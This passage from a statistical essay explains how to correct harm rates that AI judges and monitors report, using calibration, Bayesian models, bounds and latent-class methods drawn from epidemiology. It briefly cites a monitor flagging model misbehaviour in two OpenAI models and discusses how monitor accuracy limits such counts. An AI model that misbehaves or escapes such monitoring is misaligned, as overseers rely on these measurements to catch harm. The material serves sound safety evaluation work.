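They also simulated validation data that contained only severe cases, although a fifth of the infections in the survey were asymptomatic, and the estimates were too low. Adding a third distribution for the missing cases revealed the problem and corrected it. A developer whose bank contains only blatant harm could try the same, but the signal would be weak if harm is rare. In the running example, 24 of the 300 outputs that score between 50 and 89 are harmful.

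Some surveys use no labelled samples. *The prevalence and genotypic analysis of Toxoplasma gondii from individuals in Scotland* fitted two normal curves to the logarithms of blood donors' test readings and took the weight of the positive curve as the prevalence. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed shapes of the curves, which would be hard to justify for a judge's scores on rare harms.

### Probabilistic adjusted count

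A simpler method uses scores but needs only two stable averages:

θ = (s̄ − s̄₀) / (s̄₁ − s̄₀)

Here s̄ is the average score in the new batch, and s̄₁ and s̄₀ are the average scores of the labelled outputs that are harmful and harmless, respectively. Quantification researchers call this method probabilistic adjusted count. If the scores are 0 for passes and 1 for flags, s̄₁ is Se, s̄₀ is 1 − Sp, and the formula becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

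In the later batch from earlier sections, the judge flags 10% of outputs because the true rate has risen to 9.1%. If each class keeps its old distribution of scores, the three methods give very different results.

| Method | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Old predictive values, verdicts only | 2.8% |
| Old calibrated scores, averaged | 5.2% |
| Probabilistic adjusted count | 9.1% |

For the last row, we can use the calibrated scores as s. They average 50.8% on harmful outputs, 0.65% on harmless ones and 5.2% on the batch. The calibrated average captures only a fraction of the rise, equal to the share of the labels' variance that the scores explain. This share is 50% for the three bands and 20% for the verdicts. Probabilistic adjusted count divides by this share to recover the whole rise.

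In the second batch from the first table, where the chance of harm at each score is stable, the calibrated average gives the correct rate of 2.7%, but probabilistic adjusted count gives 4.2%.

### Which assumption holds

Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier. The table gives the true rate in the target data and the average estimate from each method.

| What stays the same | Classifier | True rate | Mixture | Calibrated average |
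|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Chance of a positive at each score | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Chance of a positive at each score | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave accurate estimates with the right assumption, but with the wrong one, the strong classifier was off by 3 to 7 points and the weak one by 36 to 65. A calibrated average tends to understate changes because it can't fall outside the range of the calibration curve. A mixture tends to exaggerate changes and can end up at 0% or 100%.

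Wu and Resnick suggest asking whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. If people form an opinion and then write a review, the opinion shapes the text, and the distribution of scores within each class may be stable. If readers decide whether a text is helpful, the text determines the label, and the chance of a given label at each score may be stable instead. Harm labels mostly resemble the second case, since experts read an output and decide whether it is harmful. But the chance of harm at a given score can still change, because different kinds of output can get the same score. Suppose a score of 80 means a 30% chance of harm on security questions and 60% on ordinary chat. If half of the outputs with that score are about security, 45% of them are harmful. If three quarters are about security, 37.5% are harmful.

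Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of inputs as well as overall. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for confidence scores on language models' outputs. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is sufficient for unbiased prevalence estimates under covariate shift, while ordinary calibration and standard quantification methods are not. In the paper's simulation, the bias of the standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the true prevalence. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when a language model classified political texts from four countries.

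The labelled data must cover the features that differ between batches, as Linder and colleagues emphasise. A developer can calibrate separately for topics it knows about, but not for a kind of request that appears only after labelling.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested calibrated scores from AI judges. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and generated responses with five configurations, including two sizes of Llama and one told to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano scored every response. The reference scores came from GPT-5, at about 16 times the cost, rather than from humans.

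Their recommended method has three steps:

1. Fit isotonic regression from the judge's scores to the reference scores on the labelled responses, optionally adjusting for response length.
2. Average the calibrated scores over all responses, then add the average error on the labelled ones. Each labelled response gets its error from a curve fitted without it.
3. Bootstrap by prompt, refitting the curve each time, to get the interval.

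Calibration reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The nominal 95% intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value, while the bootstrap intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Refitting the curve was essential, since intervals that treated it as known contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Calibration improved rankings less. Raw scores put 90.9% of pairs of configurations in the right order, while calibrated scores did so for 91.8%, or 94.4% with the adjustment for length.

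In a separate experiment, Landesberg and Narayan compared the method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini judged which answer was better. The positive class was "answer A wins", which made up 50.5% of pairs. J averaged about 0.41 over three configurations, although the paper also gives 0.44. Landesberg and Narayan tried five thresholds for Rogan–Gladen and used the best.

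| Method | Typical error | Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | 0.4 points | ±1.5 points | 96.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen, best threshold | 6.1 points | ±13.6 points | 98.9% |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the ninefold difference in interval width to both the division by J and the information lost by thresholding the scores. The comparison can't separate the two effects because it doesn't include a method that uses verdicts without dividing by J. The predictive-value correction is such a method, and with a J of 0.41 and evenly split classes, its intervals are about 2.4 times narrower than Rogan–Gladen intervals in large samples.

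Their next test suggests that the scores added fairly little. They changed the share of A wins among the labelled pairs and left the test data at about 51%. When the labelled share was 30%, the calibrated estimate was 14 points too low, and when it was 70%, the estimate was 14 points too high. It recovered only about 30% of the difference between the two sets, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. By the relation above, the scores explained roughly 30% of the variance in the labels, against about 17% for verdicts with a J of 0.41. That gap would make intervals only about 8% narrower, so much of the ninefold gain must come from elsewhere. With no shift, the typical error in this test was 0.9 points for the calibrated estimate and 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen, a ratio of less than four.

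Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the calibration on 50 to 200 labelled responses from each new configuration. If the average difference between reference and calibrated scores is clearly not zero, the developer should recalibrate or not publish a rate. The calibration passed this check for three configurations but failed for the unhelpful one, because its calibrated scores were 0.31 too high. It also failed on a coding benchmark when GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers.

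The check is too weak for rare harms. If the true rate were 1.3%, experts would find two or three harmful outputs on average in a random sample of 200. Even with the three-band scores, the difference would have a standard error of at least half a percentage point, so the check would usually miss an error that doubled or halved the reported rate.

### Where the scores come from

The judge's score can be the probability it gives to the word "yes", its stated confidence, the share of yes verdicts when it reads the same output several times, or points on a rubric. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that these scores are not interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

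Token probabilities are usually the best option for a judge that answers directly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites several studies that found them well calibrated on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but notes that most deployed models don't expose them. They are also less useful when the judge reasons before answering, because the reasoning may settle the verdict before the judge writes it.

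A judge's stated confidence is easy to collect but often poorly calibrated. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding that stated confidence is mostly between 80% and 100% and a multiple of five. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites another that, for models trained with reinforcement learning, stated confidence is usually less well calibrated than token probabilities. When a harm is rare, slight underconfidence about many harmless outputs can greatly inflate the estimated rate. If a judge is "95% sure" that each of the 9,600 passed outputs in the running example is harmless, averaging its raw scores implies that 480 of them are harmful, when only 26 are.

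*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compares stated confidence, repeated verdicts and a probe for judges that choose the better of two responses. The probe is a linear model trained to predict from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

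| Judge | Data | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Correct answers (PPE) | 13.1 | 20.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B | Correct answers (PPE) | 10.8 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 32B | Human preferences (PPE) | 19.4 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Repeated verdicts took ten times as much computation and were not consistently better than stated confidence. The probe had the lowest error in most cases on data like its training set, although repeated verdicts were slightly better for Qwen 32B on human preferences. The probe was underconfident on RewardBench, an easier benchmark. Stated confidence looked good there only because the judges were nearly always right, so their usual overconfidence caused little error.

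A developer with labels can correct high calibration error in the raw scores by recalibrating them. A change in calibration between data sets is a more serious problem. Qwen's stated confidence was off by 19 points on one data set and 3 on another, so a calibration curve fitted to human preferences would be wrong on RewardBench.

If a judge misapplies the rubric, it will probably make the same mistake every time, so ten repeated yes verdicts are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. For exchangeable prompts, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) treats the number of yes answers as a single measurement and allows their errors to be dependent. A developer can calibrate this count like any other score, without assuming that the verdicts are independent.

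Rubric points are not in themselves probabilities. OpenAI's severity levels from 0 to 4, for example, measure how bad the behaviour would be, and a judge may be certain of a 2 and unsure of a 4. To use the levels as scores for harm, the developer has to estimate the share of outputs at each level that are harmful.

There is less evidence on judges of harm. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models as content moderators, measures the calibration of flag probabilities and of stated scores from 1 to 10, separately for harmful and benign content. Separating them helps because an overall average, like raw agreement, can look good when most outputs are harmless. In one of the benchmark's examples, OLMo-2-7B passes a slur-free statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. If such statements get the same low scores as harmless ones, neither calibration nor a mixture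 model can tell them apart, and the developer can only find out how many there are by labelling low-scoring outputs.

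## When little is known about the judge's accuracy

A developer may have to correct a flag rate with very little evidence about the judge's accuracy, perhaps only a pilot of a few dozen labels, a validation study on an older model, or an informed guess. The corrected rate then depends partly on assumptions, which the developer can express as probability distributions or as ranges.

### A Bayesian model of the flag rate

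Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of an unknown is before the data come in. The data then make some values more plausible and others less, which gives the posterior. A yes-or-no judge involves three unknowns: θ, Se and Sp. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, use this model for a diagnostic test:

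F ~ Binomial(n, p), where p = θ · Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

TN ~ Binomial(m0, Sp)

TP ~ Binomial(m1, Se)

F is the number of flags among n outputs, and TN and TP are the judge's correct verdicts on m0 harmless and m1 harmful labels. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on each unknown, the posterior plausibility of any combination of θ, Se and Sp is proportional to

p^F (1 − p)^(n − F) · Se^TP (1 − Se)^(m1 − TP) · Sp^TN (1 − Sp)^(m0 − TN)

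For other priors, the developer multiplies this by their densities. Software such as Stan, which Gelman and Carpenter use, then draws thousands of combinations of θ, Se and Sp in proportion to their plausibility. The spread of θ across the draws shows the uncertainty about the harm rate. It reflects all three uncertainties because each draw has its own Se and Sp. No draw has a harm rate below 0% or above 100%.

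The share of outputs flagged also limits how high the judge's false-alarm rate can plausibly be. In the running example, with 200 outputs labeled harmless (6 false alarms) and 100 labeled harmful (80 caught), there is a 30% chance, based on the labels alone, that the false-alarm rate is above 4%. But the judge flagged only 4% of all outputs, so the model gives almost no weight to false-alarm rates well above that. The posterior for the harm rate has a median of about 1.5% and a 95% interval of 0% to 3.3%, slightly narrower than the Lang–Reiczigel interval of 0% to 3.9%. If the judge had raised nine false alarms on the 200 harmless outputs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be −0.7%, while the posterior interval would be 0% to about 2.4%.

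These are the shortest intervals that contain 95% of the posterior. Many programs report the central interval instead, which cuts 2.5% from each end and therefore always excludes zero, even for a model that does no harm. Gelman and Carpenter use the shortest interval because their posterior also ends abruptly at zero.

The uniform prior on θ is not neutral when harm is rare, because it treats a harm rate of 60% as just as likely as one of 1%. If the developer instead uses the prior Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%, the median from the same data falls from 1.5% to about 0.7% and the interval becomes 0% to 2.3%. The prior matters here because there are only 200 harmless labels, whereas Gelman and Carpenter expected a reasonable prior on prevalence to have little influence in their example. The posterior median is also always above zero, so adding up the medians for many harm categories will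 overstate the total, much as adding truncated estimates does.

### The Santa Clara survey

Gelman and Carpenter wrote their paper in response to the antibody survey of Santa Clara County, the same survey that DiCiccio and colleagues used to test confidence intervals. The survey team's first report estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had antibodies. That implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the county had recorded, and a fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from areas with outbreaks.

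The researchers found 50 positives in 3,330 tests, or 1.5%, and adjusted that rate for the sample's sex, ethnicity and zip codes. In validation, the test had given false positives on 2 of 401 samples. At that rate, about 17 of the 50 positives would be false. But a false-positive rate of 1.5% would account for all 50, and a test with that rate would still give two or fewer false positives on 401 samples about 6% of the time.

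With these counts and the survey's sensitivity data, Gelman and Carpenter's model gives a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8%. The model leaves out the demographic adjustment, so this interval isn't directly comparable with the published range. They conclude that 50 positives are too few to support the claim about unreported infections when the specificity is this uncertain. They don't conclude that the infection rate was zero.

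*Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) analyses the same survey and finds that the posterior has a second peak at zero prevalence, where every positive result would be false. The delta method describes the uncertainty around a single best estimate, so it can miss this second peak.

### Several validation studies

The survey team then gathered more validation data. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* gives a new total of 3,308 correct results on 3,324 known negatives. If all those samples measured the same specificity, the false-positive rate would be at most about 0.8%. False positives would then explain at most about 26 of the 50 positive results, and the infection rate would have to be above zero.

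However, the samples came from 13 separate studies. According to Gelman and Carpenter, the statistician Will Fithian found that the results differed too much for a single specificity to explain them. When he let specificity vary, using non-Bayesian methods, he could not reject an infection rate of zero. In an earlier blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), Gelman compared the Stanford study's interval of 0.7% to 1.8% with his own, 0.3% to 2.4%, and attributed most of the extra width to possible differences between laboratories.

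Gelman and Carpenter handle such differences with a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own specificity and sensitivity, drawn from a shared distribution:

logit(Sp_j) ~ Normal(μ_Sp, σ_Sp)

logit(Se_j) ~ Normal(μ_Se, σ_Se)

The logit is the log-odds, and j numbers the studies, with the survey itself as study 1. The σ values measure how much accuracy varies between studies. If σ is zero, all studies share the same accuracy and the model pools their data. If σ is large, the other studies provide little information about the survey. The model estimates μ and σ from the validation data, but with only three studies of sensitivity, the prior on σ largely determines the answer.

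| Prior on σ | Sensitivity in the survey | Infection rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (scale 1) | 6.5% to 100% | 0% to 16% |
| Stronger (scale 0.3) | 62% to 96% | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The median infection rate is 1.6% with both priors. Gelman and Carpenter chose the stronger prior because they did not believe the weaker prior's upper limit of 16%, which would require a test that detects only about one infection in ten. When they varied the priors, the upper limit depended mainly on how much sensitivity could vary, and a scale of 0.5 or less excluded implausibly high infection rates. The lower limit was stable unless the prior allowed almost no variation in specificity.

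A developer who has validated a judge on several earlier models is in a similar position when a new model arrives. Suppose the judge's typical specificity is 0.97 and σ is 0.3. The false-alarm rate would then be between 2.2% and 4.0% for about two thirds of new models. With a flag rate of 4% and a sensitivity of 0.80, the corrected harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 2.3% over that range, even if the developer knew the judge's average accuracy exactly. If σ were 1, the false-alarm rate would range from 1.1% to 7.8%. This is the same bias that comes from shared validation data, but the hierarchical model includes it in the interval. To estimate σ, the developer needs labels from many models, because even thousands of labels from one model don't show how the judge's accuracy varies between models.

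If each validation study covers both harmful and harmless outputs, the model can also include the correlation between sensitivity and specificity. A stricter judge has higher sensitivity and lower specificity, but both are higher when the outputs are easy to judge. Gelman and Carpenter therefore suggest writing the priors in terms of a test's bias and accuracy.

They also extend the model to samples that don't represent the population. Weighting the survey by sex, ethnicity, age and zip code would have created 1,856 groups for 50 positives, so they recommend fitting a regression that shares information between groups, then reweighting the results to match the county's population. A developer could do the same with topic, language and response length. Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, provide code for the re-analysis of the survey.

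### Probabilistic bias analysis

Epidemiologists also have a simpler method, probabilistic bias analysis, which needs no labels if the analyst assumes distributions for Se and Sp.

1. Choose a distribution for Se and one for Sp, based on earlier studies or on judgement.
2. Draw a value from each and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the flag rate.
3. Discard any draw that gives an impossible rate, and add random error for the sampling of the outputs.
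4. Repeat several thousand times and report the median and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Suppose a judge flags 4% of a new model's outputs, and the developer believes only that the judge's sensitivity is between 0.60 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.96 and 0.99. Drawing both values uniformly from those ranges gives a median harm rate of 2.0%, with 95% of draws between 0.1% and 4.3%. These figures leave out sampling error, which is small with 10,000 outputs. The next table uses the same ranges and changes only the shape of the distribution for specificity.

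| Most likely specificity | Median harm rate | Chance that the harm rate is above 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96, falling steadily to zero at 0.99 | 1.2% | 7% |
| All values equally likely | 2.0% | 24% |
| 0.99, falling steadily to zero at 0.96 | 2.8% | 41% |

A developer who would delay a release if that chance exceeded 20% would decide differently depending on the shape, and there is no evidence for choosing one shape over another.

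Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability in UK Police Incident Logs*, describe their correction as broadly following this tradition. A fine-tuned Llama model read each of 3,850 text segments five times, and one reviewer then checked 250 segments. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the 250, calculated how often the reviewer had changed each label to each other label, relabelled all 3,850 segments at those rates and counted incidents. Their random draws come from human checks rather than assumed distributions, and they estimate how often each of the model's labels is right, as in the predictive-value correction.

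Correction lowered the estimated share of incidents with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9% (interval 19.4% to 26.7%). It lowered the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9% (interval 2.1% to 4.0%), partly because the model had counted hotel stays as homelessness.

These intervals reflect only the chance selection of segments for review, and an analysis with assumed distributions could also account for other sources of error. The reviewer found no missed homelessness in 171 segments where the model had detected no evidence of it, so the miss rate is zero in every resample. If we instead draw the miss rate from Beta(1, 172), which follows from a uniform prior, missed cases would add about half a point to the 2.9% on average, and more than about 1.6 points in one draw in 20. The published upper limit of 4.0% is therefore probably too low.

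For mental ill health, the reviewer found 5 missed cases in 131 such segments, which account for about 2.7 percentage points of the corrected 22.9% rate. But at least 91 of the 131 were in the sample because the model had flagged possible signs of another vulnerability. People with one vulnerability may well be more likely to have another, so the miss rate could be lower in segments without such flags.

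Relins and Birks acknowledge that a single reviewer supplied all the reference labels. They argue that a different reviewer probably wouldn't reach a materially different conclusion, because many of the model's errors were obvious. A bias analysis could test this by drawing the reviewer's error rates as well.

### Bounds

A developer who can't defend any particular distribution can report every harm rate compatible with the ranges. Economists call this partial identification. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) describes it as inferring limits from imperfect data and "weak but credible assumptions". With a flag rate of 4%, the corners of the ranges above give these rates:

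| | Sp = 0.96 | Sp = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Se = 0.60 | 0% | 5.1% |
| Se = 0.95 | 0% | 3.2% |

The highest rate, 0.03 / 0.59, comes from the lowest sensitivity and the highest specificity, because then most flags are right and the judge misses many harmful outputs. The lowest rate, 0%, comes from the lowest specificity, 0.96, at any sensitivity, because false alarms alone then produce a flag rate of 4%. Checking only the corners is enough because, within these ranges, the corrected rate always rises with specificity and never rises with sensitivity.

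A minimum specificity alone can rule out a harm rate of zero. If Sp is at least 0.97, false alarms make up at most three percentage points of the 4%, so the harm rate is at least 0.01 / 0.97, or 1.0%, even if the judge catches every harm. In general, the lower bound is above zero when the minimum specificity is above 1 − p. A minimum sensitivity alone gives an upper bound. If Se is at least 0.60, the harm rate is at most 0.04 / 0.60, or 6.7%, even if every flag is right.

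The flag rate also has sampling error, which should widen the bounds. With 10,000 outputs, the upper bound rises from 5.1% to about 5.7%. If the ranges for Se and Sp are confidence intervals from a validation sample, this becomes the projection method, which DiCiccio and colleagues found to be reliable but to give long intervals. Bounds are more useful for doubts that a confidence interval doesn't cover, such as how much the judge's accuracy may have changed since the developer validated it.

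Bounds also show which assumptions a comparison depends on. Suppose the judge flags 4% of model A's outputs and 6% of model B's, and the same ranges apply to both. A's harm rate is between 0% and 5.1% and B's is between 2.2% and 8.5%, so A could be the worse model. If the developer also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models, the difference in harm rates is two percentage points divided by J. Since J must be between 0.56 and 0.94, B's harm rate is 2.1 to 3.6 percentage points higher than A's. This conclusion depends on the assumption of equal accuracy, which failed in Fiedler's experiments.

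A bound can also be used to compare two models, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. If every flag was right, Astra misbehaved less often in this sample as long as the monitor caught more than 47% (34/73) of Astra's misbehaviour, even if it caught all of Sol's.

The paper on infection prevalence deals with selection as well as test errors, since only a small and probably unrepresentative part of the population had taken a test. It assumes limits on how much untested people could differ from tested people. Developers face the same problem if a cheap filter sends the most suspicious 10% of traffic to an expensive judge. Suppose the corrected harm rate in that 10% is 1.3%. If the remaining traffic is no more harmful, the overall rate is between 0.13% and 1.3%. The paper notes that stronger assumptions about selection make the bounds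 much tighter but less credible.

### Limits inside a likelihood fit

The constrained maximum-likelihood fit by Shen and colleagues also restricts Se and Sp to ranges, calculated from the expert labels and a uniform prior. If the judge caught TP of the labelled harmful outputs and missed FN, the posterior for Se is Beta(1 + TP, 1 + FN), and a 75% interval from it becomes the permitted range. The range for the false-alarm rate is calculated the same way. The program then improves the fit in small steps, moving any error rate that leaves its range back to the nearest limit.

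When there are few labels, the ranges are wide and hardly constrain the fit. But a 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, so both ranges contain their true values in only about 56% of samples. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias in order to reduce random error. This trade-off helped on their real data sets, where failures were not especially rare.

Their theory for fixed values of Se and Sp shows how accurate outside information has to be. In the running example, with 300 random expert labels and 10,000 verdicts, fixing Se and Sp at exactly the right values cuts the standard error from 0.59 to 0.24 points. If the fixed false-alarm rate is wrong by about half a percentage point, the bias outweighs this gain in precision. The fixed sensitivity would have to be wrong by more than 30 points for the same to happen. The 300 labels measure the false-alarm rate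 only to within about one point, so they can't show whether a fixed value is close enough. The tolerable error also shrinks as the data grow.

The paper's own tests at low failure rates are discouraging. In one, 1% of outputs were failures, the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.99, and each of 1,000 runs had 100 expert labels and 10,000 verdicts. The average estimate was 1.8%, and the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 7.7 percentage points. Counting the failures among the 100 labels has a typical error of 1.0 point. At a true rate of 2%, the method's typical error was 1.2 points, slightly better than the 1.4 points for the labels alone.

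The average estimate is very close to the truth but the typical error is large, which suggests that a few runs went badly wrong. The figures would fit about 1% of runs giving estimates around 70 points too high. Shen and colleagues warn that the data may barely identify the parameters when the labels include few failures. The fitting program may also stop too early, because it stops after 200 steps and the paper checks that this is enough only at a true rate of 50%.

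At a 1% failure rate, 37% of samples of 100 contain no failures. With no failures to measure sensitivity on, the uniform prior gives it a central 75% range of 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the judge's true sensitivity of 99%. A developer counting rare harms should simulate the method at a realistic failure rate before using it.

### Priors or bounds

Gelman and Carpenter argue that every analysis makes assumptions about the test. When the Santa Clara researchers pooled their data, they assumed that accuracy never varies between studies, which amounts to a very strong, unstated prior. Bounds also require assumptions, because somebody has to choose the ranges. Setting a minimum specificity of 0.96 means treating 0.959 as impossible and 0.961 as entirely possible, which probably nobody believes. A posterior can give values below 0.96 less weight without excluding them, and it provides the probabilities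 a developer needs to weigh the downsides of delaying a release against the risk of harm.

However, the prior's influence never disappears if the data can't identify the judge's accuracy. In the bias analysis above, the median harm rate was 1.2%, 2.0% or 2.8%, depending on the shape of one distribution. A million more unlabelled verdicts would not bring these figures together, because they can't separate harm from false alarms. A bound is also easier to revise than a prior, because readers who disagree with it can put their own minimum into a one-line formula instead of running the analysis again. Bounds can also use the outside knowledge that would go into a prior. For example, Gelman and Carpenter didn't believe that the antibody test's sensitivity was below 50%. That limit alone caps the infection rate in the survey at about 3% (1.5% / 0.5, before sampling error), compared with 16% under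 their weak prior.

Bounds are often too wide to support a decision. A developer who knows only that a model's harm rate is between 0% and 5.1% can tell almost nothing about whether it is better than the previous one.

The Bayesian model seems the better choice for a developer with a few hundred labels from the outputs in question, because the labels largely determine the estimate and the prior on θ is easy to vary. If the judge's accuracy is mostly a guess, publishing the bounds would be more honest, with posteriors under at least two different priors added if a decision requires probabilities.

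Labelling the flagged outputs makes the choice less important. The harm that the judge catches is θ · Se, and it is also p · PPV, so

θ = p · PPV / Se

Once experts check the flagged outputs, estimating the harm rate no longer requires the judge's specificity. In the running example, experts could check all 400 flags in about 63 hours at the pace of the scientists in the AI-reviewer study. They would find 104 harmful outputs, a PPV of 26%. If sensitivity is between 0.60 and 0.95, the harm rate must be between 1.1% and 1.7%. Any prior on sensitivity within that range gives an estimate between those limits.

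## Estimating rates from several judges without reference labels

Every method so far needs outside information about the judge's accuracy, from labels, a prior or a range. A developer who runs several judges on the same outputs can try to estimate the true rate without this information, because how often the judges agree depends on the true rate and on each judge's accuracy. Epidemiologists use latent class models for this when a disease has no definitive test. The "latent class" is the true status of each case, which nobody observes.

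### What the pattern of agreement reveals

Suppose three judges read the 10,000 outputs in the running example. Each has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and their errors are independent given the truth. That means that once we know whether an output is harmful, one judge's verdict tells us nothing about another's. On average, the votes would fall like this:

| Judges that flag the output | Harmful | Harmless | All |
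|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Two | 50 | 26 | 76 |
| One | 12 | 836 | 848 |
| None | 1 | 9,008 | 9,009 |

The developer sees only the last column. If each judge flagged 4% of outputs at random, all three would flag the same output less than once in 10,000 outputs. They do so 67 times, so some outputs must have a property that all three tend to detect.

The rate follows from how strongly the verdicts vary together. Let c₁₂ be the share of outputs that judges 1 and 2 both flag, minus the product of their flag rates. With independent errors,

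c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ) · J₁ · J₂

where J₁ and J₂ are the judges' values of Youden's J. Let t be the average of (v₁ − p₁)(v₂ − p₂)(v₃ − p₃), where v is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, and p is a judge's flag rate. Then

t = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) · J₁ · J₂ · J₃

and dividing t² by the three pairwise terms cancels the accuracies:

t² / (c₁₂ · c₁₃ · c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)]

If K is the left-hand side, then θ(1 − θ) = 1 / (4 + K). In the example, each c is 0.0076 and t is 0.0057, so K is about 74 and θ is 1.3%. The same quantities give each judge's J, and then its sensitivity and specificity. Without any expert labels, the estimate of θ has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, a tenth of the standard error of the Rogan–Gladen correction with 300 labels.

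The equation has a second solution that fits the votes equally well: a harm rate of 98.7%, with judges that flag 3% of harmful outputs and 80% of harmless ones. The developer can reject it only by assuming that the judges do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) picks the solution that agrees better with the majority vote, which relies on the same assumption.

### Counting unknowns

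For any number of judges, the probability of a pattern of verdicts is

P(pattern) = θ · ∏ⱼ P(verdict of judge j | harmful) + (1 − θ) · ∏ⱼ P(verdict of judge j | harmless)

For a harmful output, the factor for judge j is Seⱼ if the judge flags it and 1 − Seⱼ if the judge passes it. For a harmless output, the factor is 1 − Spⱼ if the judge flags it and Spⱼ if the judge passes it. The developer looks for the values that maximise the sum of n · log P over all patterns, where n is the number of outputs with each pattern.

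The data can determine the true rates only if there are at least as many free counts as unknowns. Each judge adds two unknowns, its sensitivity and specificity, and each set of outputs adds one, its true rate. R judges can produce 2^R patterns of verdicts on an output, and the total determines the last pattern's count, so each set supplies 2^R − 1 free counts.

| Design | Unknowns | Free counts |
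|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one set of outputs | 5 | 3 |
| Two judges, two sets with different true rates | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one set of outputs | 7 | 7 |

Hui and Walter introduced the second design in 1980. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives their general condition for R tests in S populations, S ≥ R / (2^(R−1) − 1).

A developer could run two judges on ordinary traffic and on a set of attack prompts, then estimate harm rates with the Hui–Walter method. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains that the method assumes each test is equally accurate in both populations. But harmless answers to harmful requests are probably harder to judge. Suppose 30% of outputs in the attack set are harmful and both judges' specificity falls from 0.97 on ordinary traffic to 0.90 on the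 attack set. The Hui–Walter estimate would then be 1.9% instead of 1.3% for ordinary traffic, and 44% for the attack set.

The design is also imprecise for very accurate tests. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* plans a trial of a test for tuberculosis in cattle and calculates that 50,000 samples would determine a specificity of 99.9% only to within about 0.4 percentage points. That margin is four times the test's false-alarm rate and more than six times the rate at which OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra.

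### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the usual method for fitting such a model. Like the Saerens method, it uses expectation maximisation, but it estimates the judges' error rates as well as the true rate. For the three judges above, it could run as follows.

1. Guess each output's label by majority vote. This makes 143 outputs harmful.
2. Treat the guesses as labels and calculate the harm rate (1.43%) and each judge's sensitivity (0.82) and specificity (0.971).
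3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each output is harmful, which is the first term of P(pattern) divided by the whole. An output with two flags gets 68%, and one with a single flag 1.4%.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting each output as partly harmful and partly harmless according to its probability. The harm rate is now 1.31%. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

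With several categories, the algorithm has to estimate a whole misclassification matrix for each judge, which takes many more items. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested the algorithm on judges that scored news summaries on a five-point scale. With 1,600 summaries, the algorithm's scores had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a simple average of the judges. With 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526.

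The algorithm also produces estimates when the counts are not enough to determine them. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to two language models that classified code comments, a design with more unknowns than free counts. The study started the algorithm from 400 human labels and used priors that favoured accurate classifiers. Those choices must have determined the part of the estimates that the two models' verdicts could not.

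### Judges that make the same mistakes

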